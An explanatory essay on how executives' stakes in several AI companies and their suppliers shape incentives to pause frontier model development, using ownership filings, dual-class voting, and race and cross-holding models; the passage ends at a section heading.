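# Executives with stakes in several AI companies, and who gains when one company pauses

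## How one person can be tied to several AI companies

Several of the people who run leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies also own parts of other AI companies, or of their suppliers or customers. The two best-known cases are Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and has invested in firms that trade with it. These holdings matter for safety because AI developers sometimes stop work on their most capable models when they are not sure they can control them. A developer that stops falls behind, its competitors may benefit, and its suppliers may sell less. Unlike someone with shares in only one of these companies, a person with shares in several may lose on one holding and gain on another, and may also be the one who decides whether to stop.

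### The four companies

Musk is chief executive of Tesla, a publicly traded electric car maker that is shifting towards self-driving software and humanoid robots. He is also chief executive and chairman of SpaceX, which launches rockets and runs the Starlink satellite internet network. In 2023 he founded xAI, the AI developer that makes the Grok models. SpaceX has owned xAI since 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and SpaceX's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since June 2026. Tesla and SpaceX are discussing a merger, but *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026) reported that they had no agreement when Tesla's shareholders met on 3 December.

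OpenAI, led by Altman, makes ChatGPT and is not publicly traded. Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 and gave safety work as a reason, according to Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*; a listing could come as early as 2027. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is OpenAI's closest rival. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and other former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021, worried that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Its shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026.

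Grok competes with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In September 2026 Musk ranked it third in agentic coding (writing software with little human help), behind both, and predicted that SpaceX could take the lead in AI in about six months. Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight* (2026) noted that some of his earlier deadlines had slipped.

### What a pause covers

A *pause* is a developer's decision to temporarily stop training, testing or releasing its most capable models. The costs depend a lot on which of these the developer stops.

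A developer that stops training can keep selling its existing models, but it suffers later, when rivals release their next models and it has none to release. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for deployment. Developers also test models by letting staff use them before the public can, and halting that use mostly slows the developer's own work. OpenAI had done this a month earlier, after a model in limited internal use failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A developer that holds back a finished model has already paid for the training and gives up the sales that were meant to cover that cost.

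Some pauses are too short to affect anyone's fortune. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described procedures that require OpenAI's teams to stop a training run or evaluation if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. If the run resumes the next morning, no competitor has gained anything. More money is at stake when a halt lasts for weeks or months and customers start looking elsewhere.

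It also matters who else stops. In a *unilateral pause*, one developer halts while its rivals carry on, whereas in a *joint pause* all the leading developers halt together. Amodei has called for AI companies to slow the development of more powerful models, and Altman and Musk later backed the idea, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). A person can support everybody slowing down and still be very reluctant to go first, or be quite content for somebody else to do so.

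### Three ties to a developer that pauses

If one developer pauses alone for long enough to harm its business, the effect on a person's wealth depends on what that person owns.

- **Part of the developer itself.** The halt costs the owner money, because the shares lose value along with the company's prospects.
- **Part of a rival.** The halt pays, because some of the customers, staff and investors that the developer loses go to the rival.
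- **Part of a supplier or customer.** The halt usually costs money, because the supplier loses orders and the customer has to wait for a better product or find another one.

The last of these is the least certain. Contracts protect suppliers for a while. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with almost $70 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic would still owe this money during a pause. If a supplier does lose an order, the pausing company's competitors may want the same chips or data centre, so when computing power is scarce, the supplier might lose very little from a unilateral pause. It would lose much more from a joint pause, because the other buyers would have stopped too. A joint pause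 would also remove most of what a rival's owner would gain from a unilateral one.

A *cross-holding* is a stake that a person or company has in more than one firm in the same industry or supply chain. Cross-holdings can give their owner conflicting interests. Elon Musk's SpaceX competes with Anthropic through Grok. It also rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month under a contract that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to Big Technology's *Elon Musk Sold Investors The Future. Now SpaceX Has To Build It* (2026). If Anthropic halted its training, Grok would have time to catch up, but SpaceX might lose Anthropic as a customer. Whether Musk gained overall would depend on which effect was larger.

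Musk's position is not unique. Google has all three ties to Anthropic: it owns a stake worth more than $100 billion, supplies the company with computing and sells rival models.

Companies tied to the same person often do business with each other. Tesla invested $2 billion in xAI shortly before SpaceX bought xAI, and in 2025 Tesla sold xAI $430 million of battery equipment that had cost Tesla $285 million, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026). The investment gave Tesla a cross-holding. The battery sale was a *related-party transaction*, which is a deal between a company and one of its executives, directors or large owners, or another company tied to that person.

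US securities law has its own version of the definition. *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a company to disclose any transaction above $120,000 in which a director, an executive officer, a large shareholder or a close relative of one of them has a direct or indirect material interest. A person does not have an indirect material interest under the rule if their only link to the other party is a seat on its board, or a holding of less than ten percent counted together with the holdings of other related persons. Because this threshold is a percentage, it can exempt a nine percent holding in a very large company that is worth far more than ten percent of a small one. The rule applies only to companies that file reports with the securities regulator, which includes Tesla, SpaceX and Anthropic but generally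 excludes private companies such as OpenAI. It also covers only transactions, so a company would not have to disclose a decision to halt a training run under it, even if the halt moved more money than the battery deal did.

### Owning the value and holding the votes

Owning part of a company can give a person both an economic stake and voting power. Their *economic stake* is the share of the company's value that belongs to them, and their *voting power* is the share of shareholder votes they control. The two are equal when every share carries one vote, but they can differ widely at the many technology companies that have two classes of shares with different voting rights.

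Suppose a company has 1,000 shares, worth $1 billion in all. The public holds 900 Class A shares with one vote each, and the founder holds 100 Class B shares with ten votes each. The founder has a 10 percent economic stake but casts 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, about 53 percent, which is enough to win every ordinary vote.

Suppose a pause would cut the company's value by $200 million. The founder would lose $20 million and the other shareholders $180 million. If the founder also owns part of a rival, and that holding would rise by $30 million, the pause leaves the founder $10 million richer. If the founder instead owns a supplier that would lose $50 million, the pause costs the founder $70 million, most of it outside the company making the decision. Outside investments matter more when a person's economic stake in the company is small. An owner with 60 percent of the value would lose $120 million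 on the company alone, so the same outside holdings would matter much less.

*The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2019) describes the general form of this problem by comparing three kinds of company. Where ownership is widely spread, the chief executive owns little, but shareholders can replace a bad one. A majority owner is safe from replacement but bears most of the cost of a bad decision. A controller with a small stake is safe from replacement and bears little of the cost, so neither check works. Bebchuk and Kastiel call the gap between a controller's votes and economic stake the "wedge". They found that in over 80 percent of the companies they studied with two classes of shares, the governance rules would let the controller keep control with a stake below 10 percent.

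The AI companies have each separated value from votes in their own way:

- **SpaceX** uses ten-vote shares, as in the invented example, and Musk holds about 82 percent of the votes. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of large shareholders, objected before the listing. In its letter to the company CII (2026) warned that ordinary buyers would have little or no voice, even as their economic stake grew.
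- **Anthropic**'s seven founders own about 10 percent of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), yet a single special share gives them 50.1 percent of the vote. They do not choose most of the board, though. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors.
- **OpenAI** is under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the whole board of the business and can replace directors at any time while owning 26 percent of the shares, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Altman reportedly took no shares when the company reorganised in October 2025, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted.

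Altman's case is an extreme version of the invented example. If he has no economic stake in OpenAI, a pause there costs him nothing as a shareholder and can affect his investments only through other companies. But OpenAI's board can dismiss him, whereas SpaceX's board in practice cannot dismiss Musk.

Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument needs two cautions when applied to pauses. First, a small percentage can be a lot of money. The Anthropic founders' 10 percent was worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, so a halt that took a tenth off the share price would cost the seven of them about $15 billion, which they would very likely notice. Second, and more basically, Bebchuk and Kastiel measure decisions by what they do for investors, and a pause that the public needs may well be bad for investors, at least for a while. Defenders of two-class shares argue that secure founders can ignore short-term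 pressure from the market, which might punish a safety halt. In remarks from November 2026 reported in askanews' *OpenAI, Altman*, Altman made a related point about going public, saying that some things are easier to manage as a private company at a time when the industry has crucial safety decisions to make. Locked voting control therefore lets a controller pause despite impatient shareholders or refuse to pause despite worried ones.

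### Two errors

Financial ties can distort a decision about pausing in two ways. A developer that needs to pause may not do so because the person who decides would lose money. Someone may also urge a competitor to pause because they would profit from it.

An executive can profit from a decision without the decision being wrong. A pause can be right and also enrich the person who called for it, and a developer can have good technical reasons for refusing to pause even if its chief executive owns many shares. A better test is what someone with the same evidence and no money in any of the companies would have done. If that person would have paused when the executive didn't, or kept quiet about a competitor when the executive spoke up, the holdings may have done some harm.

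The errors also require different kinds of power. A person must control the developer to withhold a pause, so votes and board seats matter there. Urging a competitor to pause requires no authority. Musk has no vote that could stop Anthropic's training, but he can make public statements and lobby governments, as can any rival's chief executive. A tie to a supplier complicates this, because someone who earns rent from a competitor has a reason to say nothing when that competitor ought to stop.

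Telling an error from an honest judgment is difficult, as an episode from November 2026 illustrates. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, an interviewer asked Altman whether Anthropic's approach was safe. According to TheWrap, he said that he did not know and that the moment called for more caution. OpenAI had a reason to want investors to hesitate. Reuters' sources had said in October that it was hurrying to secure commitments from investors before Anthropic listed, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). But Altman was answering a direct question, he asked for safety standards that would bind OpenAI too, and OpenAI had paused some of its own training that summer. He could have given that answer to talk down a competitor or because he was worried about safety, and the timing alone is not enough to tell which.

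## The economics of a pause for someone who owns parts of two firms

A short formula gives the effect of one company's pause on a person who owns shares in two. Call the company that pauses A and the other company B. The person owns a fraction *a* of A and a fraction *b* of B. The pause lowers A's value by *L*. B picks up a fraction *d* of that loss, the *diversion*. If B also sells to A, the pause costs B an amount *S*, the profit it would have made on those sales. The person's gain is

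−*aL* + *b*(*dL* − *S*)

If B sells nothing to A, then *S* is zero and the owner gains from the pause whenever *d* is greater than *a*/*b*, the *break-even diversion*. Someone with 10 percent of A and 20 percent of B breaks even when B picks up half of what A loses. If the stake in B is 40 percent instead, B needs to pick up only a quarter.

An owner with a larger share of A than of B profits from A's pause only if diversion is above one, meaning B gains more than A loses. This could happen if, for instance, A's absence lets B raise its prices. More often, some of the value A loses goes to other competitors, and some disappears because customers wait.

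Suppose a pause costs A $10 billion, and the person owns 10 percent of A and 20 percent of B. The result depends on what B does:

| What B is | Diversion | B's lost profit on sales to A | Person's change on A | Person's change on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival | 60% | none | −$1.0bn | +$1.2bn | +$0.2bn |
| A supplier | none | $2bn | −$1.0bn | −$0.4bn | −$1.4bn |
| A rival that also supplies A | 60% | $2bn | −$1.0bn | +$0.8bn | −$0.2bn |

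In the last row, including the supply business turns a gain into a loss. When sales to A are counted, the break-even diversion is *a*/*b* + *S*/*L*, or 70 percent here.

Whether someone who owns parts of two companies profits when money moves from one to the other depends on the fraction they own of each, not on the dollar value of their stakes. Someone with 1 percent of a $2 trillion company and 50 percent of a $10 billion one has four times as much money in the big company ($20 billion against $5 billion). Yet for every dollar that moves from the big company to the small one, they lose a cent and gain 50 cents. Their profit is limited because a small company can absorb only so much of a big one's business.

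If an executive owns no shares in the company that pauses, as is reportedly true of Altman, *a* is zero. The executive then gains from any diversion to a company they part-own, unless that company loses more in sales than it gains from the diversion.

*S* is harder to estimate than the other quantities, since A's rivals may buy what A cancels. Stakes in suppliers also affect competition when no company is pausing. *Passive Vertical Integration and Strategic Delegation* models companies that own part of a supplier without controlling it, and finds that these stakes can raise the prices the companies' customers pay. A company that loses a customer to a rival gets some of the money back through its stake in the supplier they share, so it competes less hard for the customer.

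### How much the decision-maker values the other company

A company usually has several owners, and they may disagree about a pause because they own different things outside it. Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, set out a way to combine their interests, for use in antitrust analysis. Give each owner of A a number γ for their degree of control over A. Multiply each owner's stake in B by their γ and add up the results. Do the same with their stakes in A. Dividing one sum by the other gives the *profit weight*, which is how much A's decision-maker values one dollar of B's profit against one dollar of A's own:

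*w* = (γ₁*b*₁ + γ₂*b*₂ + …) / (γ₁*a*₁ + γ₂*a*₂ + …)

If one person has all the control, the other owners' stakes don't affect the weight, which is just *b*/*a*. A sole controller with 20 percent of A and 45 percent of B values a dollar at B 2.25 times as much as a dollar at A (0.45/0.20). The weight is the reciprocal of the break-even diversion, so the same person profits from a pause at A if B gains more than 44 cents for each dollar A loses.

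The weight is zero when a company's owners have no stake in the other firm. At a weight of one, A behaves as though the two firms had merged. Above one, A's controller prefers a dollar of profit in B to a dollar in A, and so has a reason to move value from A to B. If A overpays B by $100 million for a service, the controller in the example loses $20 million as an owner of A and gains $45 million as an owner of B, while A's other shareholders bear most of the cost. Even if half the money were wasted in the transfer, the controller would still profit, because 45 percent of the remaining $50 million is $22.5 million.

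The most familiar way to do this is to set a bad price in a related-party transaction, but transferring engineers, handing over a business opportunity, or halting a product that competes with B's would also work. Salop and O'Brien showed that a person or company that controls a rival but owns only part of it can harm competition more than a complete merger would. In the extreme case, the controller stops selling the rival's product to sell more of their own, which is economically very close to a pause.

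The same holdings have the opposite effect when B may need to pause. When deciding for B, this person counts a dollar gained by A as only 44 cents, so halting B pays only if A gains at least $2.25 for every dollar B loses. They would therefore tend to halt A too readily and be too reluctant to halt B.

Other owners can lower the weight. Suppose A has a second large shareholder, with 30 percent of A, nothing in B, and an equal say. The weight falls from 2.25 to 0.9, because it is now half of 45 percent divided by the sum of half of 20 percent and half of 30 percent. But how much say a shareholder has is a guess. O'Brien helped set out the formula, and nearly two decades later, in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2019), described knowledge of how ownership turns into control as unsettled. The guess is probably most reliable for a company where one founder can outvote everyone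 else, and much less reliable where control rests with a board that nobody dominates.

### When every developer stops

If A and B both pause, neither diverts business to the other. In the rival example, A lost $10 billion by pausing alone: $6 billion went to B, and $4 billion was lost because A's next product came late. If B pauses too, A keeps the $6 billion and loses only the $4 billion. If B also loses $4 billion from its own delay, the person with 10 percent of A and 20 percent of B loses $1.2 billion, whereas they would have gained $0.2 billion if only A had paused.

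Someone who owns 10 percent of A and nothing else has the opposite preference, because a pause by A alone costs this person $1 billion and a joint pause costs only $0.4 billion. An ordinary founder who fears falling behind should therefore prefer a joint pause, but a founder with a large enough stake in a rival does better if only their own company pauses.

Suppliers fare worst in a joint pause, because they lose orders from every company that pauses. If two companies pause and each costs a supplier $2 billion in profit, the supplier loses $4 billion, and a person who owns 20 percent of it loses $0.8 billion.

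If A alone pauses, an investor with 5 percent of every company in the industry loses 5 percent of the $4 billion that vanishes, or $0.2 billion, because the money that moves between companies stays in the portfolio. A joint pause by A and B costs this investor $0.4 billion, plus the losses at suppliers. An investor with such a broad portfolio has no particular reason to want one developer to stop instead of another. This assumes that no important developer stays outside the agreement. If one does, money is again diverted to that developer, and its owners gain.

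A joint pause probably also does far more for safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI developers that divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. The numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. When the three race, each puts half its computing power into capability research. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common rule that serves the companies' joint interest, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6 percent.

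If only one company slows to that pace, its rivals ease off from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of the one the common rule achieves. The exact share depends on the scenario, but a lone pause, which can enrich a rival's owner, reduces the risk less than the common rule does.

### Racing, and a share in the rival's success

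Most decisions about safety are smaller than a pause. A developer can run fewer tests or release a few weeks early, and competition encourages both. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how companies could keep cutting their spending on responsible development until winning is barely worth it.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this, in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

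A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model is easiest to solve when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all teams have the same safety level and one of them cuts it by a tiny amount ε:

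- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, instead of letting another team win, is worth *se*, so the expected benefit is ε*se*/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected cost is ε/*n*.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain from cutting further equals the loss, which happens at a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that number is above 1. With three teams (*n* = 3) and μ = 1, full enmity (*e* = 1) gives a safety level of one third and a 67 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity halves the chance of disaster to 33 percent. At an enmity of one third or less, no team cuts corners.

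Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They don't discuss shareholdings, but a share in a rival's success should work the same way, since it makes losing the race less bad. If each of the three companies owned 25 percent of each of the others, the winner would keep half of the prize and each loser would get a quarter. A rival's success would then be worth half as much to a company as its own, so enmity would fall from 1 to 0.5 and the chance of disaster would halve.

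Unequal stakes reduce the pressure to race more at one company than at the other. The controller in the earlier example, who owns 20 percent of A and 45 percent of B, has an enmity towards B of 1 − 2.25 = −1.25 when deciding for A, well below the range in the model. They would rather B won, so they have no reason to skimp on safety at A to get ahead of it. When they decide for B, their enmity towards A is 0.56, so some pressure to skimp remains. If they own nothing in C, their wish to beat C is as strong as ever, because a cross-holding reduces rivalry only between the companies it connects.

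In Gan's scenario, removing each company's motive to take the prize from the others closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. The figure depends on the order of the steps. If each company already counts in full the danger that its own research adds, removing that motive closes only a further 39 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the two figures are 69 and 20 percent. Gan's model does not include shareholdings, but if each of the three companies owned a third of each company, all three would try to maximise the same total. Gan's common rule has the same aim, so equal mutual ownership would in theory produce the same slow pace.

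In both of these models, the companies choose once and stick to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate in the background. Once the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, it is no longer stable for both to race, because a leader does better by slowing for a while even when its rival never slows. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and mutual restraint are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each firm expects of the other.

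In one example from this middle range, the leader could slow until the follower catches up, after which both would race. This would earn the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. Because slowing would reduce its profits by about 1.5 percent, the leader races. Calculating the follower's profits from the same equations gives a gain about twelve times the leader's loss, because the follower draws level and no disaster can happen while the leader waits. The diversion is therefore about 1,200 percent, compared with 60 percent in the examples above. An owner whose percentage stake in the follower was a tenth of their percentage stake in the leader would gain if the leader slowed down.

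So a cross-holding can make a useful slowdown more likely when the danger is real and one company's caution also protects the other. The usual account, in which a pause only moves money from one company to its rival, omits this effect. The numbers here are invented, and the diversion would be different in another example.

The two models differ on the effects of knowing about rivals' progress. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, since a team that knows a rival is close behind takes more risks. Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that starts racing can build a lead before the other notices. In their model, unlike Armstrong's, firms can punish a cheat by racing. An executive who knows the state of work at two developers might therefore help to sustain a joint slowdown, or might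 intensify a close race.

### Proposals to share the prize

If a stake in a rival's success makes racing less attractive, developers could deliberately give each other such stakes. In the best-known published ideas of this kind, developers share profits or control but don't buy shares in one another.

The closest is the windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to give away a large part of any extraordinarily large profits. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added it to the race model. The winner gives a fraction τ of the prize to good causes. The companies care about these causes to some degree, which a second enmity, *e*′, measures: at 0 a donation is as good to them as winning, and at 1 it is worthless. The clause multiplies the enmity between companies by

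(1 − τ) / (1 − τ*e*′)

With half the prize pledged and *e*′ at 0.4, this factor is 0.625. In the race between three teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster drops from 67 to 47 percent. Losers value the winner's donations, so losing is less bad for them. If the companies thought the donations worthless, the factor would be one and the clause would not make the race safer.

Bova and colleagues found that companies would benefit from signing the clause in a wide range of cases, and more often when the race is more dangerous. The clause would take effect only once every competitor had signed, to keep companies from waiting for others to go first. Enforcement is the weak point, because a company that had just won the race might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

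Two papers from 2020 make similar suggestions with less mathematics. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* argues that if developers widely committed to distributing the benefits of AI, each would gain from the others' success and might have less reason to race. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* proposes sharing control by designing AI systems that several companies and governments can oversee together. Nobody would then need to be first to have a say in how the technology is used.

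Collusion is the obvious objection, and ARCHES warns that companies which share control could use the arrangement to gain unfair business advantages. Shares in a rival would add a direct financial reason to do so, because each company would profit when the others raised their prices. Gan suggests that competition authorities could treat agreements on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. This distinction may be hard to enforce, since people who meet to discuss how fast to train models can also discuss what to charge for them.

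Even without any agreement, competition would weaken. A company that owns part of its rival gains less by winning the rival's customers, so it has less reason to cut prices or improve its products. In most industries that would be enough to count the stake as harmful, but in AI it is less clear that fiercer competition is better. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, conclude that consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances. They explain that splitting an industry's resources among more companies shifts them from safety towards speed. Risk also rises with the number of companies in Gan's scenario, where the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two companies racing, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five.

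The loss of independent scrutiny is, I think, a more serious problem for safety than higher prices are.

AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* describes a hypothetical supply chain of five companies, any one of which could become alarmed and make further progress harder for the others. If a single company did everything, there would be no race, but safety would depend entirely on that company's caution. If AI companies owned shares in one another, the industry would move partway toward that single-company case. Each developer would lose money when it exposed a dangerous flaw in another's model, and outsiders would have fewer disinterested experts to ask.

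One executive's holdings are a poor substitute for any of these schemes, because they favour whichever company the executive owns most of and can change with a single purchase or sale. A windfall clause has public terms and treats every company that signs alike.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula's largest omission is the risk of catastrophe. A fuller version would add the amount by which the pause lowers that risk, multiplied by what avoiding a catastrophe is worth to the owner. For society as a whole, this term can be enormous. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the value people place on their own lives and estimates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. For 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion, or 3,400 times the $10 billion loss in the examples above. A purely self-interested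 owner counts only their own survival and fortune, which leaves out nearly all of that sum.

Even the part of the harm that the owner does count may not affect the decision to pause. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a catastrophe that would strike everyone equally. Tan argues that if a developer expects its rival to press ahead at the same risk, it faces the same potential disaster whether it deploys its own system or waits. However large the disaster, only the prize then affects the developer's choice. Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm or having them share the prize.

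The argument depends on the assumption that one developer's restraint barely changes the danger. In Gan's scenario, that restraint lowers the danger substantially, from 75 to 57 percent. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that enough risk can make profit-seeking firms slow down, and that restraint would be easier if the firms counted the harm to society. An executive's view of a pause may therefore depend more on whether stopping one company would make a catastrophe less likely than on how bad the catastrophe would be.

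Reputation can change the size of *L*, and even its sign. A pause might frighten customers away, or it might persuade cautious ones that the company is trustworthy. Shareholders are better off if the pause prevents an accident that would have ruined the company. People also discount a call for other companies to stop when the person making it stands to profit, which discourages honest warnings as well as self-serving ones.

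Many founders want to be the person who builds and directs the technology, and shares in a rival do little to satisfy that wish. Someone can own a large part of a competitor and still hate to see it win. Armstrong and colleagues mention enmity above one, meaning that a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but they leave it out of their model. But a person who controls both companies stays in charge whichever one succeeds.

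Money also matters less to people who are already very rich. Economists often assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth. On that assumption, an extra $1 billion means about seventy times as much to someone with $1 billion as to someone with $100 billion. Greater wealth shrinks all the financial incentives together, so it doesn't change whether a person would gain financially from a pause, but fear, pride or conviction can more easily outweigh those incentives. The $200 million gain in the first row of the table would add 0.2 percent to a $100 billion fortune, probably too little to decide whether a company halts its most important work.

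## Musk's stakes and SpaceX's computing leases, from company filings

What Musk gains or loses from a pause depends mostly on the size of his stakes in SpaceX and Tesla. Press reports give different figures for both. They put his stake in SpaceX between 42 percent and just under half, and his share of its votes at 79, 84 or 85 percent. Most of these figures are correct for a particular date and method of counting.

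### What Musk owns

SpaceX filed a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 April 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and published the prospectus on 20 May. The lowest figures for Musk's stake and voting power appeared between those dates, on 21 April, when The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) reported that he held about 42 percent of the equity and 79 percent of the votes.

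The published prospectus gave Musk a higher share of the votes, 85.1 percent before the listing. He held 12.3 percent of the one-vote Class A shares and 93.6 percent of the ten-vote Class B shares, according to investingLive (2026). On 3 June SpaceX estimated that he would have 82.4 percent of the votes after it sold new shares to the public, or 82.3 percent if the banks running the sale took up their option to buy more. The 84 percent figure that also circulates matches none of these totals, but it is about what his Class B shares alone would have given him on the May numbers.

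Musk's economic stake can be calculated from the same numbers. If there were 100 Class A shares in May, there must have been about 86 Class B shares for him to hold 85.1 percent of the votes. He would then have owned 12 Class A shares and 80 Class B shares, just under half of the 186 total.

After the listing, Musk's estimated stake is lower, at about 43 percent of all shares. SpaceX expected his Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, to have 81.1 percent of the votes. Out of every 1,000 votes, that is 811 votes from about 81 shares. If he still held 93.6 percent of Class B, the whole class had about 866 votes from 86.6 shares. The other 134 votes belonged to 134 Class A shares with one vote each, and Musk owned 13 of those. He would then hold about 94 of roughly 220 shares.

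| Date (2026) | What the figure describes | Votes | Economic stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April | Press account, before the prospectus was public | 79% | 42% |
| 20 May | Prospectus, before the share sale | 85.1% | just under 50% (calculated) |
| 3 June | Amended prospectus, after the share sale | 82.4% | about 43% (calculated) |

The sale of new shares explains only part of the fall from 50 to 43 percent. SpaceX offered 556 million shares at $135 each, or $75 billion in a company worth about $1.75 trillion. That alone would have reduced Musk's stake to about 48 percent. SpaceX also had Class C shares before the listing and none afterwards. If their owners received Class A shares in exchange, that would account for most of the remaining fall. If so, "just under half" leaves out the Class C shares, and 42 or 43 percent is the better figure for what Musk owns now.

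SpaceX was worth $2 trillion in October, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump*, which makes Musk's 43 percent stake worth about $860 billion. A 1 percent fall in the share price costs him $8.6 billion, so he isn't the small-stake controller that worried Bebchuk and Kastiel. But nobody can overrule him, because the Class B shares alone elect a majority of the board, and his majority of all votes lets him choose the other directors too.

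Each Tesla share carries one vote, and press reports usually put Musk's stake at about a fifth of the company. That figure is consistent with how companies count ownership in a proxy statement, the document sent to shareholders before a vote. Under the securities regulator's rules, the count includes shares a person could acquire within 60 days by exercising stock options. Musk's share of the stock already issued is probably several points lower. It could rise, because his 2025 pay award would give him more shares if Tesla met certain targets, including some for robots and self-driving cars.

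Musk's fifth of the votes gives him a lot of influence at Tesla, but other shareholders can outvote him there, which they cannot do at SpaceX. If he alone made Tesla's decisions, he would value a dollar at SpaceX as much as $2.15 at Tesla (43 divided by 20), close to the $2.25 for the invented controller in the previous section. Tesla's other owners reduce the weight Tesla gives to SpaceX's gains, unless they also own SpaceX shares. At SpaceX, where he does decide alone, he would value a dollar at Tesla as much as 47 cents at SpaceX.

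### SpaceX's purchase of xAI, and what SpaceX shares with Tesla

In February 2026, SpaceX bought xAI, which Musk also controlled. The deal valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026). Press reports at the time valued SpaceX at about $1 trillion and xAI, whose owners received SpaceX shares, at $250 billion. SpaceX also acquired the social network X, which xAI had bought in March 2025.

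Musk was on both sides of the deal, so the split is weak evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid for xAI. xAI lost $6.36 billion in 2025, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date*. SpaceX's accountants treated the purchase as a deal under common control and restated earlier years as if the companies had always been one.

SpaceX's purchase of xAI removed one possible conflict of interest and spread the cost of a pause across more shareholders. While xAI was separate, Musk might have gained by moving money between it and SpaceX. Now money moved from Grok to the rockets or the data centres stays in the same company. Anyone who bought SpaceX shares for the satellite business also bears part of the cost if Grok stops, as does Tesla, whose $2 billion investment in xAI became a small holding in SpaceX.

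Tesla and SpaceX do not sell many of the same things, although Tesla offers Grok as an assistant in its cars. They have more in common in what they need in order to build AI:

- Both want more chips. They are working together on the Terafab, a project to mass-produce chips in the United States for Musk's companies, according to Freedom Bunker's *SpaceX Jumps On Blowout Quarter As AI Sends Revenue, EBITDA Soaring* (2026). SpaceX warned investors that it needs far more AI chips than it can get.
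- Both spend on data centres. SpaceX rents much of its own capacity to other AI companies, and Tesla has sold it batteries.
- Both need engineers who can build AI agents. SpaceX had a team on a project called Digital Optimus, after Tesla's robot Optimus, and moved those engineers to work on Grok, as IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* reported.

So if one of the companies stopped, few of its customers would switch to the other. Musk could much more easily move chips, engineers and a place in a factory's queue between them, and he could do that without a pause. If the companies merged, he would no longer have a reason to favour one over the other.

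### What Anthropic pays, and when it can leave

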